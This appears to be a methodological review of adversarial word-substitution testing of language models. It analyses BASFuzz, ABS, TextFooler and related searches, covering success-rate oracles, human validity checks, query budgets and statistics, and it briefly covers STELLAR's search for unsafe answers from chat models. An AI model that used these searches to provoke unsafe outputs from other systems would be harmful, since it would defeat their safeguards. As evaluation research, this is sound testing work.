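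In the second row, the swap removes the last shared four-word sequence, so BLEU falls to zero. One common smoothing rule would give .13, which still counts as a failure. Synonyms can cause the same problem, because a correct translation of a synonym may also use a word not in the reference.

The third row has the same kind of error as the contract clause in the BASFuzz paper. The oracle misses this error if it is the only difference from the reference.

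Editing the instruction adds another risk, because the search may replace the word "English". If one of its ten substitutes names another language, a model that follows the new instruction will score close to zero. Xiao and colleagues describe no rule against replacing this word.

They also do not state whether they excluded seeds that already scored below 0.2. Almost any edit would leave such seeds below the threshold, so every method would succeed on them. The greedy baseline succeeded on only 2.3% to 8.6% of seeds, so they probably account for few of the counted failures. However, many seeds may have started just above 0.2, where a harmless rewording is enough to bring the score below the threshold.

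If Phi-4 and Llama 3 both correctly translate a word as "car", both outputs will differ from a reference that says "vehicle". Such mismatches could account for some of the high rate of transfer from Phi-4 to Llama 3, which Xiao and colleagues take as evidence of flaws common to both models.

#### Where the threshold comes from

Xiao and colleagues cite a paper by Sun and colleagues for the value of 0.2, but that paper's tool, TransRepair, uses BLEU differently. It compares the translation of the edited sentence with the model's own translation of the original, and reports an inconsistency when BLEU is below 0.906. This threshold allows far less difference in wording, which is reasonable because both translations come from the same model.

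Sun and colleagues chose the threshold by experiment. They labelled 100 translations from Google Translate by hand as consistent or inconsistent, then took the value that agreed best with their labels. They tested it on another 298 edited sentences, each translated by Google Translate and by a second system:

| | Google Translate | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Reported as inconsistent | 107 | 128 |
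| False alarms | 20 | 11 |
| Share of all 298 translations | 7% | 4% |
| Share of reported failures | 19% | 9% |
| Real inconsistencies missed | 20 of 107 | 23 of 140 |

Sun and colleagues call the error rates acceptable because they are below 10% of all translations. For a success rate, the error rate among reported failures matters more, and it is more than twice as high. BASFuzz would need a similar test of its own threshold, since neither the 0.906 threshold nor these error rates apply to comparisons with a human reference.

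#### Grammatical errors and missing human checks

Xiao and colleagues report an average of 12.5 grammatical errors per successful BASFuzz input, the lowest of the seven methods they compare. They counted the errors with LanguageTool, a rule-based grammar and spelling checker, and argue that the low number reduces false positives.

The figure of 12.5 errors is hard to interpret without a count for the unedited seeds. BASFuzz changes 3.7% of the words on average. If each changed word caused one error, an input would need more than 330 words to contain 12.5 errors, but the inputs are sentences with a short instruction. Most of the errors must therefore have already been in the seeds or be mistakes by the checker. For example, an English checker might flag many of the Czech, German or Russian words as misspelled.

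Xiao and colleagues report no human judgement of the inputs or the translations. They rely instead on perplexity and on the share of words changed, which they consider more reproducible than subjective human evaluation. These measures can show that an edit is fluent or small, but studies with human readers suggest that such edits often change the meaning.

### What human readers found

#### Fluent edits can be wrong

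Dyrmishi and colleagues recruited 378 people to read texts of at most 50 words from film and business reviews. Each person labelled five edited and five unedited texts as positive or negative, without seeing the other version of any text. Nine methods, run with their default settings, produced the edited texts, all of which had fooled a sentiment classifier.

Readers gave the expected label to 71.9% of the edited texts and 88.8% of the unedited ones. The methods differed widely:

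| Method | Source of substitutes | Readers gave expected label | Readers suspected a computer | Readers saw added grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | word embeddings | 85.9% | 61.5% | 50.5% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 74.8% | 65.5% | 48.0% |
| Particle swarm | HowNet | 63.5% | 68.5% | 39.1% |
| BAE | language model | 55.4% | 50.6% | 29.0% |
| CLARE | language model | 55.4% | 55.9% | 16.4% |

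TextFooler often damaged the grammar but usually left the sentiment intact, while CLARE usually kept the grammar intact but often changed the sentiment. A language model may fill the gap in "The film was ___" with "great" or "terrible", and both are fluent, so low perplexity does not show that an edit is valid.

The share of words changed was also a poor guide to whether readers gave the expected label. Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the two, although the share did affect how suspicious and how clear a text seemed. Replacing a single word can reverse a review's meaning. LanguageTool found errors in only 17.7% of the edited texts, while readers reported added errors in 40.6%.

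The result for BAE and CLARE is close to the 50% that guessing would produce, and it is consistent with very different shares of valid texts. If the edits clearly reversed the sentiment of every invalid text, about 57% of the texts would be valid. If the invalid texts had no clear sentiment, so that readers guessed, only about 14% would be valid. Both estimates assume that readers label valid texts as accurately as unedited ones. An "unclear" option in the questionnaire would have helped distinguish the two cases.

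#### Stricter constraints leave far fewer failures

Morris and colleagues took 100 successful inputs for each combination of method (TextFooler or a genetic algorithm) and dataset, and had ten people compare each input with its original. The raters marked, from 1 to 5, how strongly they agreed that the changes preserved the meaning. The average was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for the genetic algorithm, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues required.

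They then tightened TextFooler's constraints until raters agreed on average that the meaning was the same. This took a minimum similarity of 0.9 between the swapped words, up from 0.5, and 0.98 between the whole texts. They also added a grammar check but kept the same greedy search. Its success rate against BERT collapsed:

| Constraints | IMDB | Yelp | MR | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
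| Original | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Matched to human judgement | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% | 7.2% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity had the largest effect. Removing it raised the success rate again, to between 53% and 87%, whereas removing the grammar check raised it by less than two percentage points.

A threshold of 0.9 leaves most words with no substitute, so it rejects many good edits as well as bad ones. These results therefore do not mean that about 90% of the original failures were false. The original success rates are too high, but the strict ones probably leave out some real failures.

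#### The figure of 90% from AdvGLUE

Wang and colleagues used 14 attack methods to build the AdvGLUE benchmark and report that around 90% of the generated examples were invalid or ambiguous. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), a study of Tibetan, cites this figure as a reason to have people check adversarial texts.

However, the 90% includes inputs that no person had read. An automatic filter first removed inputs that failed to fool two other models. It also removed word-level edits that changed more than 15% of the words. Five people then labelled each remaining input, which stayed in the benchmark if at least four of them chose the original label.

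The published filter rates allow the human stage to be measured separately for the five word-level methods. Readers rejected an average of 53% to 71% of the inputs they saw, depending on the task. The rate was lowest for film reviews and highest for MNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

Even these shares overstate the effect of the edits. A single annotator was right on 80.4% of unedited MNLI pairs. If annotators made mistakes independently, about a quarter of unedited pairs would fail the same four-out-of-five test. The automatic filter probably also raised the rejection rate, because a text whose meaning has changed is likely to "fool" all three models and so reach the annotators.

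#### Milder results

Some tests found few invalid edits. In *A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020), readers were 2% less accurate on 100 edited IMDB reviews than on the originals. These reviews are long, so a few bad swaps may leave the overall sentiment clear. Sun and colleagues judged 397 of 400 edited sentences to be valid, after their filter discarded 79% of candidates. One of the three invalid edits changed "Two earthquakes" to "Six earthquakes" in a sentence that gave two magnitudes.

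The share of valid inputs depends on the edits, the filter, the length of the texts and the question readers are asked, so none of these figures can replace a check of BASFuzz or any other method.

### Correcting a success rate

A tester can estimate the share of real failures for each method from a sample:

1. Draw the same number of successful inputs at random from each method's results.
2. Mix them with unedited seeds, remove anything that identifies the method, and shuffle.
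3. Have several people judge each item without seeing the expected answer. For a classifier, they label the text or mark it "unclear". For a translator, people who know both languages read the edited input, including the instruction, and decide whether the output is a correct response to it.
4. Count a success as valid if the model was right on the seed, the edited text meets the rules of the test, and most judges find the model's answer wrong.
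5. Multiply the method's success rate by its valid share.

The unedited seeds show how often people disagree on texts the search has not changed. They also make it harder for judges to assume that every text is faulty.

If the test also requires the edit to preserve the meaning, researchers can show raters both versions and ask, as a second question, whether the changes preserve the meaning. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" the versions are instead, because people tend to call two texts similar when they have most of their words in common.

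The rule for combining annotators' answers has to be the same for all methods. The Tibetan study keeps a text only if every annotator gives it 4 or 5 out of 5 for visual and semantic similarity. If each annotator accepts a good text 90% of the time, independently of the others, this rule would keep 73% of good texts with three annotators and 59% with five.

#### When the correction reverses a ranking

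Suppose two methods search from the same seeds:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 60% |
| Valid successes in the sample | 45 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| Corrected success rate | 36% | 42% |

Method A leads by 20 percentage points before the correction and trails by 6 after it. A sample of 100 successes per method is too small to show which method is really ahead. The 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −3.5 to 15.5 points, counting only the uncertainty from sampling the successes. If 400 successes were sampled from each method and the same shares were valid, the interval would run from about 1 to 11 points.

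Data from Wang and colleagues suggest that correcting for inputs that readers reject can reverse the ranking of two attacks. On film reviews, TextFooler had a success rate of 95.4%, and TextBugger, which introduces typing errors, had 88.1%. Readers accepted 37% of the TextFooler inputs they saw and 78% of the TextBugger inputs. If these shares held for all successes, the corrected rates would be about 35% for TextFooler and 69% for TextBugger. The true figures may differ because readers saw only the inputs that had passed the automatic filter.

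A corrected success rate measures how many real failures a method finds, which may be fewer than the number of seeds that can fail. Most searches stop at the first counted failure. If it is false, the same seed may still have a real one, so a tester who can check inputs during the run should reject the false failure and let the search continue. The correction also leaves out real failures that the oracle missed, such as an output with "must" in place of "may". To estimate how common these are, people have to judge a sample of the outputs that the oracle passed.

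#### Using a language model as the judge

Human labels are expensive, so a tester may want a language model to judge most of the inputs. This requires a smaller set with human labels to measure the judge's own errors. Let q be the share of successes that the judge calls valid, s the share of truly valid ones that it accepts, and f the share of invalid ones that it accepts by mistake. The estimated valid share is then

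v = (q − f) / (s − f).

If the judge accepts 80% of all successes, 95% of the valid ones (s) and 40% of the invalid ones (f), the estimated share of successes that are valid is (.80 − .40)/(.95 − .40), or about 73%. The tester has to measure s and f separately for each method, because a judge may accept a fluent wrong word more readily than a typing error.

The search should also not use the judge. If it can query the judge and keep only the inputs the judge accepts, the judge becomes part of the oracle, and a stronger search will find more of the judge's mistakes too.

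## Comparing whole methods on equal terms

A published method usually combines a search with its own edits, constraints and settings. If it finds more real failures than another method, any of these may be the reason. To find out which search is better, testers have to hold everything else equal, and few comparisons do so completely.

### What to hold equal

A fair comparison first requires that the methods search the same space. Yoo and colleagues point out that the TextFooler paper compared its method with an earlier genetic algorithm, although TextFooler checked its texts with a sentence encoder and the genetic algorithm used a language model. Another paper reported that its sampling method beat the same genetic algorithm, but it had dropped the constraints meant to preserve meaning. Even with identical settings, two methods can search different spaces. The original genetic algorithm and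 particle swarm combine words from two texts without checking whether the result still meets the constraints, so Yoo and colleagues added that check to both.

Every method also needs the same query budget. It is best to report success at several budgets, because the ranking of the methods can change between 100 queries and 5,000. The average number of queries per success is a poor substitute. Suppose method A breaks 30 seeds with 50 queries each, while method B breaks the same 30 with 50 queries each and 10 harder ones with 1,000 each. B then averages 288 queries per success and A averages 50, although B is just as fast on every seed that A can break.

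The stopping rule affects both the number of queries a search uses and the quality of the input it returns. If one search stops at its first failing input and another continues until the score no longer rises, the second can use more queries and change more words even if it reached a failure sooner. A tester can compare the two on equal terms by recording each search's query count and current input at its first failure.

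All methods should start from the same seeds, and the tester should record the result for each seed. Suppose one method breaks 472 of 1,000 seeds and another breaks 427. If the methods ran on separate random samples, the 95% interval for the lead of 4.5 percentage points runs from about 0.1 to 8.9. If they ran on the same seeds, and the first method broke every seed that the second did plus 45 more, the interval narrows to between 3.2 and 5.8.

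Methods also have to apply the same rule to seeds that the model already gets wrong. If the model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 seeds and a search breaks 450 of the other 900, the success rate is 50% if the 100 seeds are excluded, 55% if they count as successes and 45% if they count as unbroken. Xiao and colleagues exclude such seeds in the ABS paper.

Papers most often neglect to equalise tuning effort. Developers try several settings for their own method and run the rivals with published ones. Suppose a developer tries ten settings on 100 pilot seeds each, and all ten have a true success rate of 75%. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 82% on average. A final run on new seeds removes this bias, but not the advantage of having settings that suit the model. Removing that advantage requires giving every method the same number of tuning trials on the same pilot seeds.

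### Repeated runs and effect sizes

Many searches make random choices, and a language model may answer the same input differently from one query to the next. Running each method only once can therefore rank the methods wrongly. In a guide to evaluating randomised algorithms in software engineering, Arcuri and Briand recommend running each method repeatedly and comparing the results using the Mann–Whitney U test and the Vargha–Delaney effect size.

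The Mann–Whitney test ranks the runs of both methods together and checks whether one method's runs tend to rank higher. With n runs per method, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose n runs out of 2n. For three runs per method this is 2/20, or .10, so the test cannot reach the usual threshold of .05 even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. The minimum is .029 for four runs and .002 for six. Xiao and colleagues ran each ABS experiment three times, which is too few for this test, but used six runs for BASFuzz.

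The Vargha–Delaney effect size is the chance that a random run of method A beats a random run of method B, with ties counted as half:

A₁₂ = (wins + ½ · ties) / (number of pairs).

Six runs of each method make 36 pairs. If A wins 27 of them and ties 2, the effect size is 28/36, or .78. A value of .5 means neither method has the advantage.

An effect size can be large even when the difference is small. If A's six success rates all lie between 70.1% and 70.6% and B's between 69.1% and 69.6%, A's rate is higher in every pair. The effect size is 1 and the p-value is .002, but the difference is only about one percentage point. A paper should therefore also give the difference in percentage points, with an interval.

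Repeated runs on one set of seeds measure the randomness of the search and the model, but not how much the result would change with other seeds. A tester can cover both sources of variation by drawing new seeds for each run and, in each run, giving every method the same seeds.

### The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues

In 2020, Yoo and colleagues made the first broad comparison that held the search space constant. They tested BERT on Yelp reviews, short film reviews (MR) and sentence pairs (SNLI), and an LSTM on the two review datasets. They used 1,000 seeds each for Yelp and SNLI and 500 for MR.

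Each method ran in three search spaces, which took substitutes from counter-fitted embeddings, HowNet and WordNet respectively. All three required the same part of speech and a text-level similarity of at least 0.9, and the embedding space also required a similarity of 0.9 between the swapped words. Combining the three spaces with five pairs of model and dataset gave 15 scenarios.

For BERT on the Yelp reviews, with no query limit, two of the spaces gave these results:

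| Method | Embeddings: success | Queries | HowNet: success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, random order | 29.9% | 61 | 72.3% | 279 |
| Greedy, mask ranking | 33.2% | 187 | 92.3% | 344 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 89.3% | 11,015 |
| Full greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 93.2% | 3,668 |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% | 5,546 | 95.6% | 19,810 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 96.6% | 62,346 |

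In the embedding space, the gap between the weakest and the strongest method is 17.3 percentage points. Switching full greedy search from embeddings to HowNet raises its success rate by 53.7 points, about three times as much. Greedy search in random order breaks 72.3% of seeds with 279 queries in the HowNet space, while particle swarm breaks 47.2% with 20,279 queries in the embedding space. A paper that compared a new random-order method using HowNet with a particle swarm using embeddings could therefore report a large improvement even though the new method is a much weaker search.

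#### What the stronger searches cost

The table also allows an estimate of what each additional broken seed costs. If a method has success rate s₁ and uses q₁ queries per success, and a stronger one has s₂ and q₂, the extra cost per additional success is

(s₂q₂ − s₁q₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

For the embedding space, with times at the 1.9 seconds per query that BASFuzz needed on Phi-4, this gives:

| Change of method | Gain in success | Queries per additional broken seed | Time |
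|---|---|---|---|
| Random order to mask ranking | 3.3 points | 1,300 | 42 minutes |
| Mask ranking to full greedy | 6.3 points | 4,100 | 2 hours |
| Full greedy to beam search | 3.2 points | 64,000 | 34 hours |
| Beam search to particle swarm | 4.5 points | 160,000 | 3.5 days |

The actual query counts are higher, because the calculation leaves out queries on seeds that no search broke. A tester might accept all four steps on BERT, where a query takes a fraction of a second, but the last two are hard to justify on an LLM unless missing a failure would have very serious consequences.

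Across the 15 scenarios, particle swarm's success rate averaged 1.2 percentage points higher than that of beam search with a width of 8, but, excluding one outlier, it used 6.3 times as many queries. Nearly all of this lead comes from the six scenarios with long Yelp reviews, where it averages 2.8 points. It averages 0.1 points in the nine scenarios with shorter texts, and beam search is ahead in three of those. The genetic algorithm did worse. It used more queries than the same beam search in 11 scenarios and had a higher success rate in only one.

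#### Effects of length and budget

On short inputs, the order of the methods that use few queries can also reverse. For SNLI with embeddings, full greedy search needed 7 queries per success and mask ranking needed 22, at almost the same success rate (19.8% and 19.3%). Under these strict constraints, most words have no substitute, so mask ranking uses most of its queries on words it cannot change.

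When Yoo and colleagues limited the number of queries on Yelp and MR, the ranked methods led at small budgets, and full greedy and beam search overtook them at larger ones. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm did worse. On SNLI, ranking often didn't improve results enough to justify the queries it used. The best method therefore depends on both the query budget and the text, and a single success rate can't show how it varies with either.

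The benchmark reports one success rate per cell, with no confidence interval. On MR, a one-point difference corresponds to five seeds, and many of the smaller gaps between methods are too uncertain to support a ranking. The large effect of the search space and the differences in the number of queries do not depend on these gaps.

### How far random sampling gets

Berger and colleagues added simpler baselines in 2021. Their random baseline goes through the words of a seed in random order, tries one random substitute for each, and keeps it only if the score improves. A second version, called continued sampling, passes over the text repeatedly until the label changes or it reaches a limit. Of two other baselines, one always takes the nearest allowed substitute and the other always takes the farthest.

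They compared these baselines with the searches from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark on BERT, both with the strict embedding constraints and without constraints. In the second case a search could use any of a word's 50 nearest neighbours. On MR, they found:

| Method | Strict: success | Queries | Words changed | Unconstrained: success | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One random pass | 11.5% | 5 | 11.9% | 68.3% | 12 | 50.6% |
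| Farthest substitute | 12.3% | 5 | 11.2% | 78.3% | 11 | 27.1% |
| Continued sampling | 17.3% | 15 | 13.9% | 98.7% | 16 | 37.5% |
| Greedy, mask ranking | 17.8% | 30 | 11.8% | 99.6% | 154 | 16.6% |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 21.8% | 175 | 10.1% | 100% | 2,504 | 8.9% |

Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics are enough on these benchmarks, which they consider too easy without constraints and too restrictive with them. Their results support this conclusion when the task is to find any failure. Without constraints, continued sampling breaks 98.7% of seeds with an average of 16 queries. Beam search breaks all of them but averages 2,504 queries, which is about 190,000 extra queries for each additional seed it breaks.

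In the same table, however, continued sampling changes 37.5% of the words and beam search 8.9%, which in a 20-word review is seven or eight words against about two. With no constraint on meaning, a text with seven random substitutions is much less likely to keep its sentiment than one with two, so many of the successes from continued sampling may be false failures. Beam search's extra queries do help when the task is to find a failure with few changes.

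The strict setting is a harder test of the claim because the edits are similar in size. Continued sampling finds 79% as many failures as beam search with 9% of the queries. Each additional failure from beam search takes about 790 queries, or 25 minutes at 1.9 seconds per query. Over seven runs, the standard deviation of continued sampling was 0.2 points, so random variation in its sampling does not explain the 4.5-point gap. The gap may even understate the value of the search, because continued sampling has a larger search space: unlike the other methods, it can edit the same word more than once.

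Berger and colleagues used only the two datasets with short texts. On the longer Yelp reviews, Yoo and colleagues had found much wider gaps between methods, including the one of 17.3 points in the embedding space. Their random-order search was also stronger than the one-pass random baseline, because it tried every substitute for a word and kept the best.

In the unconstrained results, nearly every method succeeds on nearly every seed, so the success rate doesn't separate good searches from poor ones. A tester can restore the difference by limiting the edits, for example by counting only failures with at most 10% of words changed. The comparison then needs a random baseline in the same search space, because only the lead over that baseline measures the benefit of guidance.

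### BASFuzz and its rivals

The comparisons on LLMs from 2024 and 2025 compare whole methods, each with its own edits. In the BASFuzz paper, Xiao and colleagues tested five open models, all from 2024: Mistral 7B v0.3, Phi-4, InternLM2.5 20B, Yi-1.5 34B and Llama 3 70B. They used three translation and three classification datasets for each model, and drew 1,000 seeds at random for each experiment.

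The averages over the 15 translation settings and the 15 classification settings are:

| Method | Translation: success | Words changed | Classification: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASFuzz | 77.7% | 3.7% | 78.3% |
| MORPHEUS | 72.4% | 17.4% | – |
| ABS | 62.9% | 8.5% | 73.3% |
| ABFS | 58.7% | 6.9% | 71.2% |
| VFA | 58.5% | 4.7% | – |
| Seq2Sick | 49.6% | 5.1% | – |
| TextFooler | – | – | 67.9% |
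| PWWS | – | – | 66.3% |
| GreedyFuzz | 4.9% | 5.1% | 33.1% |

ABFS and VFA are recent methods for LLM software, and Seq2Sick is an older one for networks that generate text. GreedyFuzz is the greedy baseline that Xiao and colleagues built for the comparison.

The 90.3% success rate in the abstract is for BASFuzz's best single setting, German-to-English translation with Llama 3, where MORPHEUS reached 86.8%. On average, BASFuzz leads MORPHEUS by 5.3 points. The lead ranges from 0.01 points for Russian with Mistral to 17.1 points for German with InternLM, with a median of 3.2. Xiao and colleagues mark BASFuzz's success rate as significantly better in 14 of the 15 translation settings, all except Russian with Mistral, but they give no effect size.

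If two methods were equally good, 15 tests at the .05 level would produce less than one false positive on average. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall lead. But several conditions differed between the methods, and a significance test cannot correct for that.

#### Settings and stopping rules

Xiao and colleagues chose BASFuzz's settings in pilot experiments but kept the competing methods' settings from their original papers. They say this keeps the comparison fair and reproducible. It does improve reproducibility, but several of the competing methods had settings meant for much smaller networks. BASFuzz did use the same settings for every dataset and model, so they were not tuned to each case. Its median lead is 3.2 points, so even a modest benefit from tuning could change the ranking in several comparisons.

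The difference in edit size, however, helps MORPHEUS's success rate. MORPHEUS changes more than four times the share of words that BASFuzz does. Under a common limit of 10% of words changed, it would probably lose many of its successes and BASFuzz few. The two methods also search different spaces, inflections for MORPHEUS and related words for BASFuzz, so neither the success rates nor the edit sizes show which search is better.

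The stopping rule could also explain part of the difference in edit size. The original MORPHEUS searches for the lowest translation quality it can reach, whereas BASFuzz stops once BLEU falls below 0.2. Xiao and colleagues adapted the older methods' goal functions to LLM software, but if their version of MORPHEUS still continued past the threshold, it would have made unnecessary edits and queries on seeds it had already broken.

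#### Time and excluded methods

BASFuzz's reported time advantage depends heavily on the method it is compared with. It took 2,164 seconds less per success than MORPHEUS, which is an unusually slow method. That is a reduction of 83%, which implies averages of about 444 seconds for BASFuzz and 2,608 for MORPHEUS. Compared with ABS, BASFuzz took 160 seconds less, a reduction of about 27%.

Xiao and colleagues included only methods that needed at most 180 minutes per success, which excluded the population methods. This limit is sensible for testers who can't spend longer, but the highest success rate in the table is then only the highest among methods that met it, and stronger searches might break more seeds. Giving every method the same time limit per seed would have let the comparison include the slow methods. They would have scored poorly at that limit, but readers could have seen by how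 much.

#### A weak greedy baseline

BASFuzz's lead over GreedyFuzz doesn't measure what beam search and annealing add to a well-built greedy search. GreedyFuzz has a success rate of only 4.9% on translation, but the classification results suggest that something other than greedy search is wrong with it. TextFooler and PWWS also use greedy search, and they reach 67.9% and 66.3% on classification, about twice GreedyFuzz's rate. On news articles with Yi-1.5, GreedyFuzz breaks 2.2% of seeds, while TextFooler breaks 74.4% and PWWS 75.3%.

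For classification, the paper's text compares BASFuzz's 78.3% with TextFooler's 67.9%, a lead of 10.4 points. BASFuzz's lead over the strongest alternative, ABS at 73.3%, is 5.0 points.

### Why the lead of ABS shrank

ABS appeared much stronger when Xiao and colleagues first presented it. The paper's abstract gives an average success rate of 86.1%, although its 15 results average 81.5%. The best rival, PWWS, reached 68.2%. ABS led the best rival by more than 5 points in 10 of the 15 settings, and it needed between 4 and 219 fewer queries per success than PWWS.

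The largest gap was on AG's News, the dataset of news articles. There ABS led PWWS by 23.3 points. When the same group ran both methods again for the BASFuzz paper, the lead on this dataset was 7.5 points. A change of this size could suggest that the first result was unreliable, but the two papers share no model. Four of the five come from the same families in newer versions, and the fifth is from a different family:

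| Model | First paper: ABS | PWWS | Lead | Second paper: ABS | PWWS | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (v0.2, then v0.3) | 98.1% | 44.2% | 53.9 | 66.9% | 68.5% | −1.6 |
| InternLM 20B (2, then 2.5) | 71.6% | 54.0% | 17.5 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 0.4 |
| Yi 34B (1, then 1.5) | 76.0% | 73.7% | 2.3 | 75.9% | 75.3% | 0.7 |
| Llama 70B (2, then 3) | 70.9% | 56.5% | 14.4 | 68.4% | 61.5% | 6.9 |
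| Llama 2 13B, then Phi-4 | 74.6% | 46.0% | 28.6 | 73.1% | 41.8% | 31.2 |

Each average depends heavily on a single model. Without Mistral, the average lead in the first paper falls from 23.3 to 15.7 points. Without Phi-4, the average lead in the second falls from 7.5 to 1.6. The leads on individual models range from −1.6 to 53.9 points, so a tester can predict little about a sixth model from an average over five.

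In the four families that appear in both papers, ABS's average lead fell from 22.0 points to 1.6. ABS's own results changed little except on Mistral, where it had reached 98.1% with heavy edits, changing 9.1% of the words compared with 1.2% on Yi. Most of the shift comes from PWWS, which improved on all four families, including by 24 points on Mistral and 18 on InternLM. TextFooler also improved on all four.

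Unequal tuning can explain only part of this. In the first paper, Xiao and colleagues adjusted the maximum beam width of ABS to the dataset and the model. In the second, ABS was a baseline and ran with its published settings. Those settings could have lowered the success rate of ABS, but they could not have raised that of PWWS or TextFooler.

That leaves the models and the testing software. The newer model versions may be easier to mislead with greedy word swaps, or the program that Xiao and colleagues built for the second study may run the older methods better. Both changed at once, so we can't separate the two explanations using the published results. Running both programs on the same model with the same seeds would separate them.

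Neither ABS nor BASFuzz is compared with a random search of the same space. The results of Berger and colleagues make this a serious omission. Much of the two methods' success may come from edits that would often work in any order, and no one has measured how often they do on these models.

### Guided search against random tests of LLM applications

Random baselines are more common in work that tests complete LLM applications. In *STELLAR*, from January 2026, an evolutionary search chooses the features of each test, and a language model writes a question with those features.

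In the safety part of the study, each method had two hours to provoke unsafe answers from each of six models. In the navigation part, each had three hours to find bad answers from two in-car assistants that recommend places such as restaurants. One assistant used open data, and the other was an industrial system from BMW. The results are averages over six runs, with about 1,000 tests per run and more than 234,000 in total.

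Random search is the cleanest comparison because it drew from the same features as STELLAR under the same time limit. A second baseline chose tests to cover combinations of four features at a time. The third, an existing safety-testing tool called ASTRAL, used its own smaller set of features, so its results also reflect a different search space.

STELLAR found more failures than every baseline on every system. The share of its tests that failed was on average 2.2 times that of the best baseline in the safety part and 2.5 times in the navigation part. The differences were significant by the Mann–Whitney test, with large Vargha–Delaney effect sizes. The share also depended on the model, with 80% of STELLAR's safety tests failing on Mistral 7B and 27% on GPT-5-Chat.

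An equal time limit is a reasonable choice here because it counts the time each method spends on its own computation as well as on queries. However, the number of tests then depends on how fast the tested model answers, so the study also reports failures as a share of tests. A language model judged the answers, so its mistakes affect the failure counts.

#### Number of failures and variety

STELLAR's advantage shrinks or reverses when the aim is to find different kinds of failure. The study clustered all failures by similarity and measured the share of clusters each method reached. On Mistral 7B, random search reached 92% and STELLAR 82%. Random search also reached more clusters on DeepSeek-V2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen 3, and the two tied on GPT-4o. On GPT-5-Chat, where failures were rarest, STELLAR led 98% to 96% in the safety part and 96% to 87% on the open navigation system.

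These percentages favour the method with more failures, because each failure is another chance to reach a new cluster. On the weaker models, random search covered more clusters despite finding fewer failures, so the percentages considerably understate how varied its failures were. A guided search tends to return to regions where it has already succeeded.

The follow-up, *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (September 2026), corrects for this. For each combination of system, model and run, it randomly draws as many failures from each method's results as the method with the fewest failures found. It repeats the draw 20 times and averages the measurements.

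It also measures how evenly the failures are spread, using a normalised entropy that ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose a method finds 100 failures in 10 clusters, with 91 in one cluster and one in each of the others. It has reached every cluster, but its entropy is only .22. If it had found 10 in each, the entropy would be 1.

The new study is larger, with more than a million tests in 18 configurations, and includes models from 2026 such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemma4-E4B. It adds assistants that control car functions such as windows and climate. Every method had two hours per run.

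The versions that reward variety found fewer failures than the original STELLAR but covered a broader range of failure types on all five systems. The version with the best compromise samples several candidates at random for each test it replaces and takes the one least like the failures already found.

Guided search kept its lead over random tests in nearly all configurations, so its advantage extends to current models, at least for tests built from features. The advantage may not hold on models that fail very easily. The study left out several small models for navigation because they had failed more than 90% of tests in preliminary runs. At that rate, even if the model failed every test guided search chose, guided search would find less than 12% more failures than random search with the same number of tests.

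## Dividing a gain among search space, search method and components

When one method outperforms others, any of the differences between them could explain the gain. In *Testing Heuristics: We Have It All Wrong*, Hooker (1995) objected that competitions between heuristics show which is faster but not why, and argued for controlled experiments instead. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, similarly criticised papers that combine several changes without establishing which one produced the gain.

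Xiao and colleagues report an average success rate of 79.1% for LEAP, the particle swarm with Lévy flights, compared with 73.0% for the older particle swarm. LEAP differs from the older method in its source of synonyms, starting velocities, inertia rule and mutation step. Any of these differences, or a combination of them, could account for the 6.1-point gain.

Xiao and colleagues argue that BASFuzz's consistent lead over its rivals suggests an advantage from "methodological innovations" as well as from its components working together. The lead alone cannot support this, because an ordinary beam search with a better list of substitutes might have led by as much.

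The BASFuzz ablation is better evidence. In an ablation, researchers rerun a method with a component removed or replaced, and each version is called an *arm*. Every BASFuzz arm was tested on Phi-4, with the same three translation datasets as the main experiments.

### Space and search in BASFuzz

ABS takes synonyms from WordNet. BASFuzz takes related words from a multilingual version of WordNet and keeps the ten that an embedding model rates closest in meaning. The two methods also search differently. Two arms of the ablation lie between them, one with BASFuzz's search space and a plain beam search, the other with BASFuzz's full loop and WordNet synonyms:

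| Version | Czech | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 41.9% | 46.5% | 60.6% |
| Plain beam search, BASFuzz's space | 54.7% | 64.1% | 62.0% |
| BASFuzz's loop, WordNet synonyms | 52.0% | 64.2% | 59.9% |
| BASFuzz | 64.6% | 72.7% | 69.9% |

On Czech, BASFuzz leads ABS by 22.7 points. Plain beam search in BASFuzz's search space, without annealing or an adaptive beam width, leads ABS by 12.8 points. Adding those two components provides the other 9.9. Replacing BASFuzz's space with WordNet synonyms lowers its score by 12.6 points, which gives almost the same split.

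The split is less stable in the other languages. For German, if we go from ABS to BASFuzz through plain beam search, the space accounts for 17.6 points and the loop for 8.5. If we go through the WordNet arm, the space accounts for 8.5 points and the loop for 17.7. For Russian, the space accounts for 1.4 points and the loop for 7.9 through plain beam search, compared with 10.0 and −0.7 through WordNet.

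The routes give different results partly because ABS adds its own width rule, backtracking and settings to a plain beam search with WordNet synonyms. The first step of either route removes all these additions as well as changing the space or the loop. In German, replacing ABS raises the success rate by about 17.6 points whether the next arm has the new space or the new loop. Some of that gain may therefore come from ABS performing badly on German rather than from either improvement.

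The comparison is cleaner without ABS. Replacing the search space of the full BASFuzz with WordNet lowers its result by 12.6 points on Czech, 8.5 on German and 10.0 on Russian. Removing both annealing and adaptive width instead lowers it by 9.9, 8.5 and 7.9 points. On Phi-4, the choice of substitutes therefore matters at least as much as these two parts of the loop together.

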